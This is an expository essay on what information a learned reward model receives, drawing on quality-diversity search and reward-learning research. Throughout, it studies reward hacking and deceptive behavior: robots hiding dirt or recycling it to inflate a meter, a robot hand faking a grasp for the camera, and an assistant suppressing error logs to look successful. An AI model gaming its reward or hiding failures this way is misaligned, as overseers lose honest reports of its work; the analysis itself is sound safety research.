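# Choosing What a Learned Reward Model Sees: Outputs, Weights or Behavior Descriptors

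## What does it mean to judge a policy by a description of its behavior?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behavior, and developers use the scores to train the system. It usually learns from people or other AI systems picking the better of two examples of behavior. Developers turned to learned scores because for many goals nobody can write a good formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, a result that most people can recognize but hardly anyone could define in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

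A reward model receives only a description of behavior, such as the full text of an answer, a video clip, a few measurements, or perhaps the numbers inside the system being judged. Someone chooses that description before training starts. Differences it leaves out cannot change the score. The system can also learn to increase anything the description includes, whether or not the quality people had in mind increases with it.

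Researchers in quality-diversity (QD) search have faced a similar choice since about 2010. They build collections of good solutions that behave differently from one another, so they have to decide what counts as different. They summarize how a system behaved with a short list of numbers or labels, called a behavior descriptor. Much of the experimental evidence on good and bad descriptions comes from this field, but applying it elsewhere takes some care.

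### From weights to score

A policy is the rule by which an AI system picks its next action or its next word. In most current systems the rule is a neural network, and the network's weights (a few thousand numbers in a small robot controller, billions in a language model) determine it completely. Running the policy produces trajectories, which are records of the situations the system met and what it did in each. Chance and the surroundings come in at this point, so one policy can yield many trajectories. A function φ condenses them into a description, and a second function g turns the description into one number:

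weights → policy → trajectories → description φ → score g(φ)

The options differ in where φ taps this chain.

| Description | Where φ taps the chain | Vacuum robot | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Before any run | Parameters of the controller | Parameters of the model |
| Internal activity | During a run, inside the policy's network | Activations as the robot crosses the room | Hidden vectors as the model writes |
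| Raw outputs | The trajectory itself | Every movement, or the video of it | The full response |
| Hand-designed descriptor | After the run; people choose the summary | Patches of dirt still visible | Marks on a checklist of criteria |
| Learned descriptor | After the run; an algorithm finds the summary | A few numbers distilled from many logged runs | A few numbers fitted to judgments of similarity |

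Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *AutoQD* that researchers often record a two-legged robot's pattern of foot contacts, which separates walking from hopping. The closest equivalent for language models is a rubric, a weighted checklist that another language model uses to grade a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as Σ wₖ·sₖ, where sₖ is the response's score on criterion k and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Here people (or a model) write the criteria, and g is the weighted sum.

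An algorithm can also choose the descriptor. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis run each policy, turn its trajectories into a long vector, and project that vector onto the few directions in which the better policies in their collection differ most. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask an evaluator which of two solutions looks more like a third, and fit the descriptor to the answers.

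Judging a policy by its raw outputs is easy to confuse with judging it by its internal activity, because a reward model for text is itself a neural network with internal activity. It computes a hidden vector from the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls this vector φ and gives its size as 4,096 entries if the underlying model is LLaMA 7B and 12,288 if it is GPT-3. The vector depends only on the text. Judging a policy by its internal activity means using the policy's own hidden vectors, which can differ between two policies that wrote the same sentence.

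Information is lost at each step from weights to policy to behavior to descriptor. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the policy. Two different policies can behave alike in every test anyone runs. A very large number of trajectories can share one descriptor, just as many robot blueprints share one height and weight.

### Fitting the score to comparisons

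Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person marked one clip as better, called a tie, or declined to compare. An average answer took three to five seconds. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and the clip's score is the sum. For two clips with scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

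P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. With a reward gap of 0, each clip is predicted to be chosen half the time. With a gap of 1, the clip with the higher reward is predicted to be chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the clip the person chose. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes however large the gap is.

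In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy trains against the current reward model while people compare new clips of its behavior, and the reward model is refit as their answers accumulate. A simulated robot learned to backflip this way from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience.

The same formula applies to language models, with two responses to one prompt in place of two clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that turns its final hidden state into a single number. Developers then train the policy to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues note that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's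 weaknesses and get no better at the task.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. If g is a weighted sum with weights η, the difference in scores is η·(φ₁ − φ₂), and fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences between descriptions. If two responses have the same description, their scores are equal whatever η is, the prediction stays at 50%, and the comparison contributes nothing to the fit. The person may have had an excellent reason for choosing one over the other, but the scores can't reflect it because they depend only on the descriptions.

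### One run and the whole policy

People compare individual runs, or trajectories, but training changes the policy that produces them. If G is the score of one trajectory, the score of a policy π is J(π), the average of G over all the trajectories π might produce. A judge who watches only a few clips of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase in one run out of a hundred will probably see nothing broken and approve of the robot.

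Some properties of a policy show up only across multiple runs. Language-model training usually rewards one complete response at a time. If one model answers every request for a poem with the same good poem, and another writes a new, equally good poem each time, both get the same average score, because no individual response shows the repetition.

It also matters whether one averages before or after applying g. Take a robot that leaves no dirt in half its runs and ten patches in the other half. If g gives −1 to anything above six patches and 0 otherwise, averaging the scores gives −0.5. Averaging the dirt first gives five patches, hence a score of 0, and the bad half of the runs has vanished. (When g is a weighted sum the two orders agree.)

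The standard complete description of a policy is its occupancy measure: how often, discounted over time, it visits each pair of state and action. For state s and action a,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, and the eleventh about 0.035. The weights add up to 1, so μ is a probability distribution. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses μ to write a policy's (normalized) return under a reward function R as Σ μ(s, a)·R(s, a). So the return under any reward that accumulates step by step depends on the policy only through μ.

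Hedayatian and Nikolaidis rely on the stronger fact that, under standard assumptions, no two policies have the same occupancy measure μ if they can observe the full state and choose actions from the current state alone. μ therefore fully describes such a policy's behavior. But it is far too large to use in full for any realistic robot, let alone a language model, so usable descriptors keep a few summaries of it, estimated from a sample of runs.

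### What quality-diversity search does with a descriptor

The best-known quality-diversity (QD) algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail. An engineer could use it to find fast robots with many different builds.

1. The engineer picks a measure of quality (speed) and a few descriptor dimensions (height and weight).
2. The engineer cuts each dimension into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. This grid is the archive.
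3. The algorithm generates a batch of random designs, simulates each one, and measures its speed, height and weight.
4. Each design goes into the cell for its height and weight. If two designs land in one cell, the faster one stays.
5. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, copies the design in it, alters the copy at random, and simulates the result.
6. The new design takes its cell if the cell is empty or the occupant is slower. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
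7. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The engineer ends up with the fastest tall, heavy robot the search found, the fastest short, light one, and so on. Some cells stay empty, either because such a robot is physically impossible or because the search missed it. The algorithm cannot choose a design's cell in advance, since it has to evaluate the design to find out where it belongs. When the designs are policies, the algorithm alters network weights, quality is the return, and the descriptor summarizes the policy's runs. Descriptors have to be short, because with ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions make 100 cells and six make a million.

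Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that the descriptor typically records how a solution solves the problem, while a separate fitness value records how well. In the engineer's archive, a tall robot is no better than a short one, because height only determines which other robots it is compared with.

Reward models lack this separation. They compute the score from the description, so some descriptor values score higher than others and training pushes the policy toward them. In the rubric formula, each criterion is both a dimension of the description and a term in the score. This is the main limit on borrowing from QD, because its experiments are good evidence about which behaviors a descriptor distinguishes but weaker evidence about what a policy will do once it is rewarded for higher values of that descriptor.

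The limit is not absolute, because a QD search favors new cells, and a policy can enter one by reaching the descriptor value in a way nobody intended. But once those cells have good occupants, a policy gains nothing by going further along the same dimension. Even Ding and colleagues, who present their learned descriptors as analogous to reward models, use a separate function to measure quality.

### Two things called "deception"

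In QD research, an objective is deceptive if immediate improvements on it lead the search away from the goal. The term doesn't imply that anyone is misled. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping requires first pushing them together. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. An older definition, from Goldberg in 1987, concerned how small genetic building blocks combine. Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to ignore the objective and search for novel behavior.

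A policy can also earn a high score by deceiving the judge, when its behavior makes the evaluator believe something false. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to pick things up learned to hover in the camera's line of sight, where it looked to the evaluators as if it were holding the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this kind of deception using overestimation error, which is the amount, if any, by which the return a person would infer from what is visible exceeds the true return. The definition does not require the policy to intend to deceive. In the paper's example, a software assistant sends error messages where the user never sees them. The user takes the silence for success, so training on the user's preferences rewards hiding the errors.

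Broader exploration helps a search escape a deceptive objective, but it also makes the search more likely to find any blind spot in the judge. The two problems therefore need nearly opposite treatment.

### Ten patches of dirt

A vacuum robot works in a room with ten patches of dirt. Its owner wants the dirt gone and has a camera that counts the patches visible at the end. The robot also has a meter that counts the patches it picks up. The robot could follow any of three policies.

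| Policy | Visible at the end | Meter | Score: −visible | Score: −visible + meter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A removes eight patches | 2 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| B pushes nine under a rug | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C sucks up and dumps the same dirt over and over | 2 | 20 | −2 | 18 |

With the camera alone, B scores higher than A, although the true reward ranks A higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a stand-in reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, so this one is hackable. Adding the meter corrects the order, with A scoring 6 and B scoring −1, but it also lets C beat both with 18.

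Changing the weight on the meter does not help. If each patch on the meter counts for w, A beats B when w is above 1/8, but C beats A for every positive w.

Authors have imagined such robots for decades. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an agent scored on the dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) closes its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess, and pours bleach down the drain if rewarded for using cleaning supplies. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), a vacuum punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. Unlike the robot hand, these are thought experiments, and they show only that such scores allow this behavior.

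C is a case of reward hacking in the broad sense, in which the score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Laidlaw and colleagues set a stricter test, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also adopts. The stand-in reward must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of some ordinary base policy, and the optimized policy must do worse than that base policy by the true reward. If C finishes with eight patches in its bag, it leaves the room as clean as A does, so it does not count as reward hacking under this test when A is the base policy. A policy that runs the meter up to 40 and leaves all ten patches on the floor, for a score of 30, does count.

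A QD archive that used the same two descriptors, and measured quality separately by the dirt actually removed, would put A, B and C in three different cells, so none would displace another. An owner looking through the archive might well wonder how a robot took in twenty patches in a room that had ten.

A better g could penalize any meter reading above ten. This fixes the case of C, because C's description (2 visible, 20 on the meter) differs from A's (2 and 8). But a fourth policy could push nine patches under the rug, then suck up and dump the tenth nine times and leave it on the floor. Its description would be 1 visible and 9 on the meter, the same as for a robot that removed nine patches and left one, so every g would give the two the same score.

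## What can a reward model not see once its description is fixed?

A robot that hid nine patches of dirt and a robot that removed nine had the same description, so every scoring function g gave them the same score. The argument works for any description φ and any two policies π₁ and π₂:

1. Suppose φ(π₁) = φ(π₂).
2. Then g(φ(π₁)) = g(φ(π₂)) for every g, because a function returns one output for each input.

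Collecting more comparisons or using a larger network to compute g does not help the reward model distinguish two policies with the same description, because the proof holds for any number of comparisons and any network size. If φ describes single runs, the reward model also cannot distinguish two policies that produce each description equally often, because their average scores are equal.

When cleaning and hiding produce the same description, its score depends on the mix of runs in the training data. Suppose 95 of the 100 runs with one patch visible and nine on the meter come from honest robots. People who inspect the rooms will mostly like these runs, so the reward model will learn a high score for the description. If the policy then shifts from cleaning to hiding, its score will stay the same. New comparisons would lower the score, but for honest robots too.

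### Rewards that add up over time

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. As the previous section noted, when such rewards are added up over time, the expected return depends on the policy only through the occupancy measure μ. Because expectation is linear, we can group the terms of the expected return by state and action instead of by time, and the coefficient of each R(s, a) is then μ(s, a).

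But μ does not record which events happened in the same run. Suppose two robots, Repeat and Switch, each start at a dock on each of two days and clean either the kitchen or the hall. Their owner wants both rooms cleaned by the second evening. Each robot picks its first room by tossing a coin. On the second day, Repeat cleans the same room again and Switch cleans the other one, so only Switch does what the owner wants. Yet each robot cleans the kitchen with probability 1/2 on each day, so they have the same μ, and any reward computed separately for each day and then summed gives them the same expected return.

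Both robots have to remember the first day, so the earlier result that no two memoryless policies share a μ doesn't apply to them. But the problem also arises without memory, as the four fixed plans kitchen–kitchen, hall–hall, kitchen–hall and hall–kitchen show. Under a day-by-day reward, the two repeating plans have the same total return as the two switching plans, because each pair contains each room once on each day. So no such reward can rank both switching plans above both repeating ones. The designer can fix this by including the first day's room in the second day's state, but the description then grows with every fact it has to carry forward.

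*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines three ways of stating a task and shows that, for each of them, no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where risk matters as well as the average outcome. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective and argue that none can both express everything the others can and be optimized easily with current methods. They also point out that many reward models, including the one behind the simulated backflip, assume a Markov reward.

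### What happens to an attribute that the score omits

Suppose a robot has ten hours a week to divide between the kitchen (x hours) and the hall (y hours). The owner's true utility is log x + log y (natural logarithms), so each extra hour in a room is worth less than the last. The score counts only x.

| Kitchen hours x (the score) | Hall hours y | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
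| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts with one hour in the kitchen, the score and the utility rise together until kitchen time reaches five hours. Someone who saw only this range would conclude that the score works well. Between 9.9 and 9.99 hours, the score gains less than 1% while the utility drops by 2.29. As y approaches 0, the utility falls without limit.

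*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens in general. In its model, the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value. Increasing any attribute raises both a person's utility and the use of a limited resource. The robot gradually improves a score that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the score, and do better. This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be a perfectly acceptable place. For utility to end up below any level one cares to name, two conditions have to hold:

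- **Compactness:** for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. In other words, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than u.
- **A low floor:** at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The cleaning example meets both conditions, although strictly its attributes are log x and log y, which have no lower bound. If the owner guaranteed the hall one hour a week, utility could never fall below 2.20. If utility were x + y, it would stay at 10 however the robot split its time. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. When utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if the utility gained per unit of resource never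 increases and eventually shrinks to zero.

They also simulate a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility peaks at 20, when each attribute is 5. A score that counts only revenue and engagement peaks when those two are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1. When the system started with high diversity and well-being, utility rose at first and then fell below its initial level. The same happened for every pair of attributes they put in the score, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the fall.

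One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes. Every gain in the score is then a gain in utility, provided the score values the included attributes correctly, but the robot needs a way to tell which attributes were omitted. Another remedy is to revise the score as conditions change. At x = 1 and y = 9, a little extra kitchen time is worth nine times as much as the same time in the hall, so rewarding x is right for now, but the owner has to intervene by x = 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small changes that raise a score built from the attributes that currently matter most also raise utility, as long as the robot wastes no resources. Without that assumption, the safest course in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. Both remedies require someone to keep track of the attributes that the score leaves out.

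An extra term can be as harmful as a missing one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step toward the real goal. The agent can stay there, or move on to the real goal and then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance. If the score includes even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average score stays there forever, even though reaching the real goal earns a large reward.

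### When the judge has the narrow view

A designer might respond by giving the reward model a description that leaves nothing out. This doesn't help if the people who supply the comparisons saw less. Lang and colleagues study a judge who sees only an observation O(s) of a run s, such as a log file. The judge forms a belief B about which runs could have produced it, and compares observations by the return that they would expect under that belief. The apparent return of a run is

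G_obs(s) = the average of the true return G(s′) over runs s′ drawn from B(s′ | O(s))

and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the runs of policy π. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend on the state without randomness, standard training favors the policies with the highest J_obs. This is true even though their reward model can read the full run, because the judge's answers contain only apparent returns.

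They define two ways this goes wrong, using the overestimation error from the previous section, written E⁺ here, and the underestimation error E⁻, for runs that look worse than they are.

- **Deceptive inflation:** compared with a reference policy, the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It gains by looking better than it is.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average E⁻ than the reference policy but also a lower true value J. It gives up real value to prove how well it is doing.

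Suppose one policy is truly optimal but does not maximize J_obs, and another maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal. If observations are deterministic, the J_obs maximizer must have at least one of the two faults relative to the optimal policy. This follows because, for every policy, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻, with the errors averaged over its runs. The J_obs maximizer has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ lower, which is overjustification, or both.

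The paper's example of a software assistant that hides error messages shows both. The assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The total return is 1 if it stops after the drivers, 11 if CUDA installs, −4 if CUDA fails and the log reports it, and −5 if CUDA fails and the assistant suppresses the error. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to no attempt. The user therefore estimates an expected return of 1 − 6q for such a log, compared with −4 for a log that reports a failure. Hiding an error gets a higher estimate than reporting it whenever q is below 5/6, or about 83%.

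| Policy | True / apparent value (50% chance of success, q = 0.5) | True / apparent value (10% chance of success, q = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.86 |

To a moderately suspicious user, hiding errors looks best, at 4.5, although honest logging is truly better. When the user is very suspicious and the installation will probably fail, the right choice is to stop after the drivers. But silence looks terrible to this user, so the assistant attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, to show that it has nothing to hide. In this example, more suspicion removes deceptive inflation but causes overjustification. Lang and colleagues checked the 5/6 threshold (and its equivalents for other penalties) with a simulated judge, and the learned behavior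 switched where the formula predicted. In other experiments, language models have misled real people.

If the designers know the judge's beliefs, they can try to correct for the judge's view in training by looking for a return function whose average under those beliefs matches the comparisons. This correction led to the optimal policy in three of four test cases where standard training had learned a suboptimal one. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had turned error messages off. The comparisons therefore determine only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes, and a reward function that gives a very high reward for success with errors turned off fits the data perfectly. By the same analysis, one of the three successes was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed it to luck.

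Even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs generally does not fully determine the return function. The inferred function can still differ from the true one by a constant and by any component that averages to zero under those beliefs for every observation. If zero is the only such component, the correction recovers the true return, and small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Finding out what the judge believes is harder. Lang and colleagues concede that people do not form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modeling what people expect about the features that matter for reward.

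### Can a score leave anything out and still be safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an almost entirely negative answer. A score is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean, and a robot either cleans a room or does not. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. Roughly, a designer can leave rooms out of the score if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it includes.

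This safety disappears once policies can act at random. Suppose a lazy robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while a diligent robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The attic-and-bedroom score ranks the lazy robot higher, at 0.5 against 0.4, even though its true reward is 0.5 and the diligent robot's is 1.4.

The paper proves that, over the set of all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), the only unhackable scores are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank every policy equal. The proof relies on returns being linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. If two reward functions don't point in the same direction in the space of these visit frequencies, some small change in behavior raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and a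 policy whose probabilities can vary freely can make that change. The result also holds for policies close to optimal or close to deterministic, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction.

The result is less restrictive for a finite set of policies, such as a fixed archive of a few hundred policies from a quality-diversity (QD) search. As long as the policies don't all have the same visit counts, there is always some unhackable score that ignores a distinction the true reward makes. But the theorem guarantees only that such a score exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't check whether a particular score is safe.

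The paper acknowledges that its definition is very strict. It counts a score as hackable even if training would never find the policies that the score misranks. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often training will go wrong, though it is still a good reason not to trust a score merely because it looks like a simpler version of the goal.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues judge reward hacking against a base policy, a looser standard than hackability according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It allows a positive result. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

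true gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It is the average of μ_new/μ_base − 1 over the new policy's states and actions, so it grows quickly when the policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a score gain of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. With a score gain of only 0.5, the bound is −0.125 and guarantees no improvement. The new policy also has to stay within states and actions that the base policy visits at least occasionally.

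This suggests training on the score minus a penalty for distance in occupancy space. Language-model training usually penalizes distance in action space instead, by comparing what the two policies would do in each state that the new policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no action-space penalty can guarantee an improvement. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy stays close to it in every action, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

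Both penalties were tested in five settings. In each, the score correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the score alone led to reward hacking.

- **Traffic:** a few self-driving cars earn a score for average speed, when the goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, they block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the score omits the political cost.
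- **Glucose:** the score puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid, and the score also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.
- **Language model:** a small reward model supplies the score, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), using χ² for both penalties.

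| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action | Not run |

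The occupancy penalty did better in all four settings where the two penalties differ, and by a wide margin in the glucose setting. The two are mathematically the same for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, so the result matters more for agents that act over many steps.

I would be wrong to read the table as a recipe, however.

The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose it this way. The choice of occupancy measure also matters. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted states but not actions, the traffic result fell to −2.18, well below what the action penalty achieved. In the pandemic setting, even the better penalty recovered little of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

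### Too much description to learn from

Most of these results favor fuller descriptions, but none of them accounts for the number of comparisons people would have to make. For a weighted-sum score with weights η, a comparison affects the fit only through η·(φ₁ − φ₂), so n comparisons can constrain η in at most n directions. The simulated backflip took about 900 comparisons. If a description had 4,096 entries, like the hidden vector of the LLaMA 7B reward model, 900 comparisons would leave at least 3,196 directions in which the weights could change without affecting the prediction for any of those comparisons. The usual penalty on large weights sets η to zero in those directions. Two behaviors that differ only in those directions then get the same score, just as if the description had left the difference out.

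The full occupancy measure has the same problem in all but the smallest environments, and compressing it into a few numbers again risks losing something important.

Irrelevant features can also lead a reward model to learn the wrong reward from preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that distractor features, which play no causal part in what people prefer, can make this problem worse, as can noisy answers and a partial view of the state. A designer can therefore do harm by adding a feature as well as by leaving one out. In the study, policies trained on the wrong rewards generally moved away from the behavior in the training data, toward high predicted reward and low true reward.

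## What goes wrong when a reward model reads raw outputs?

A designer worried about leaving something out of a description can give the reward model the policy's full output instead. Reward models for text usually take in the prompt and the complete response, so nobody has to guess beforehand which features will matter.

The backflipping robot shows why this is attractive. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, using the robot's backward rotation, its height, its backward speed and the work done by its joints. The robot trained on this formula flipped, but less elegantly than the one trained with under an hour of human comparisons. People could see elegance when they compared clips, but none of the formula's four quantities measures it.

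Reading raw outputs also leaves room to correct the reward model. Suppose people discover that a chatbot invents quotations. If the reward model reads the full response and the quoted document, new comparisons can in principle teach it to penalize invented quotations. A reward model that reads only a response's length and tone can't learn this from any number of comparisons.

Giving a reward model the full output guarantees only that some scoring function could tell good responses from bad ones. Training produces one particular function, and that function still bases its scores on a summary of the output.

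### A feature space nobody chose

The summary is the reward model's last hidden layer, a vector h from which the small added layer computes the score:

r = w·h + b

where w is a single list of weights and b is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, builds every one of its tools on this equation. In the notation used so far, φ is h and g is a weighted sum.

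Suppose a hidden vector h has only two entries, one that rises with correctness and one that rises with length, and the weights w are 1 and 0.5. A short correct answer with h = (2, 1) scores 2.5, while a long wrong answer with h = (1, 4) scores 3. An engineer who had picked these two descriptors would quickly see that the model was rewarding length. But real hidden vectors have thousands of unlabeled entries. Training shapes both h and w to predict people's choices, so h can encode anything that helps predict those choices, including features people would have excluded if asked.

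This last step also discards information. In one of the models that Nadaf examines, the hidden vector has 4,096 entries and can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reward models as lossy compression for a similar reason in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A flawed reward model might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the compression keeps surface features such as length and deferential formatting because they are easy to measure, and that policies then exaggerate these features because that is easier than reasoning better. They present this as a hypothesis, but much of the evidence below fits it.

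### What researchers have found in the hidden layer

Nadaf tested two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses each. To track how the score develops, Nadaf multiplied each network's intermediate state by w after each of its 32 layers. In Skywork, the gap between the better and the worse response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, the gap reached half its final size between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the quality tested.

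The score is also an exact sum of contributions from the network's components, but the largest contributions are not a reliable guide to what drives it. On one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.60 to the score gap, far more than any other component. But when Nadaf replaced that block's activity with its activity on the other response, the score barely changed. Doing the same to the first block changed the score by 30.31. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing its activity averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, so the exact values mean little, but they don't support inferring causes from contributions.

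Nadaf also looked for directions in Skywork's hidden space that correspond to concepts, and measured how closely each lines up with w (1 is a perfect match).

| Concept | Alignment with the reward direction | Change in score per unit added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
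| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

Agreement and verbosity rank above helpfulness, which is a little alarming. However, confidence and hedging are near opposites and both raise the score, so the six directions probably share a component unrelated to their names. Every entry in the last column is between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment, roughly what the linear formula would give, so the column adds less information than it seems to. In ArmoRM, no alignment exceeded 0.080.

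Other researchers let an algorithm find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few of them, with strengths fᵢ. Because the score is linear in h, it splits in the same way:

r ≈ Σ fᵢ·(w·dᵢ) + constant

If people can name the dictionary entries, they get a readable list of what raised the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such a dictionary into the reward model itself.

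Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply the idea when the original reward model is unavailable:

1. They collect responses from a language model before and after training on human feedback.
2. They train a new network to pick out the one response from the trained model among four from the original. In theory, training with the usual penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so the change in behavior reveals the reward up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.
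3. They fit a sparse autoencoder to the layer just before this network's score.
4. They take a few hundred responses already known to be hacked and flag the features that raise the score on them by unusually large amounts.

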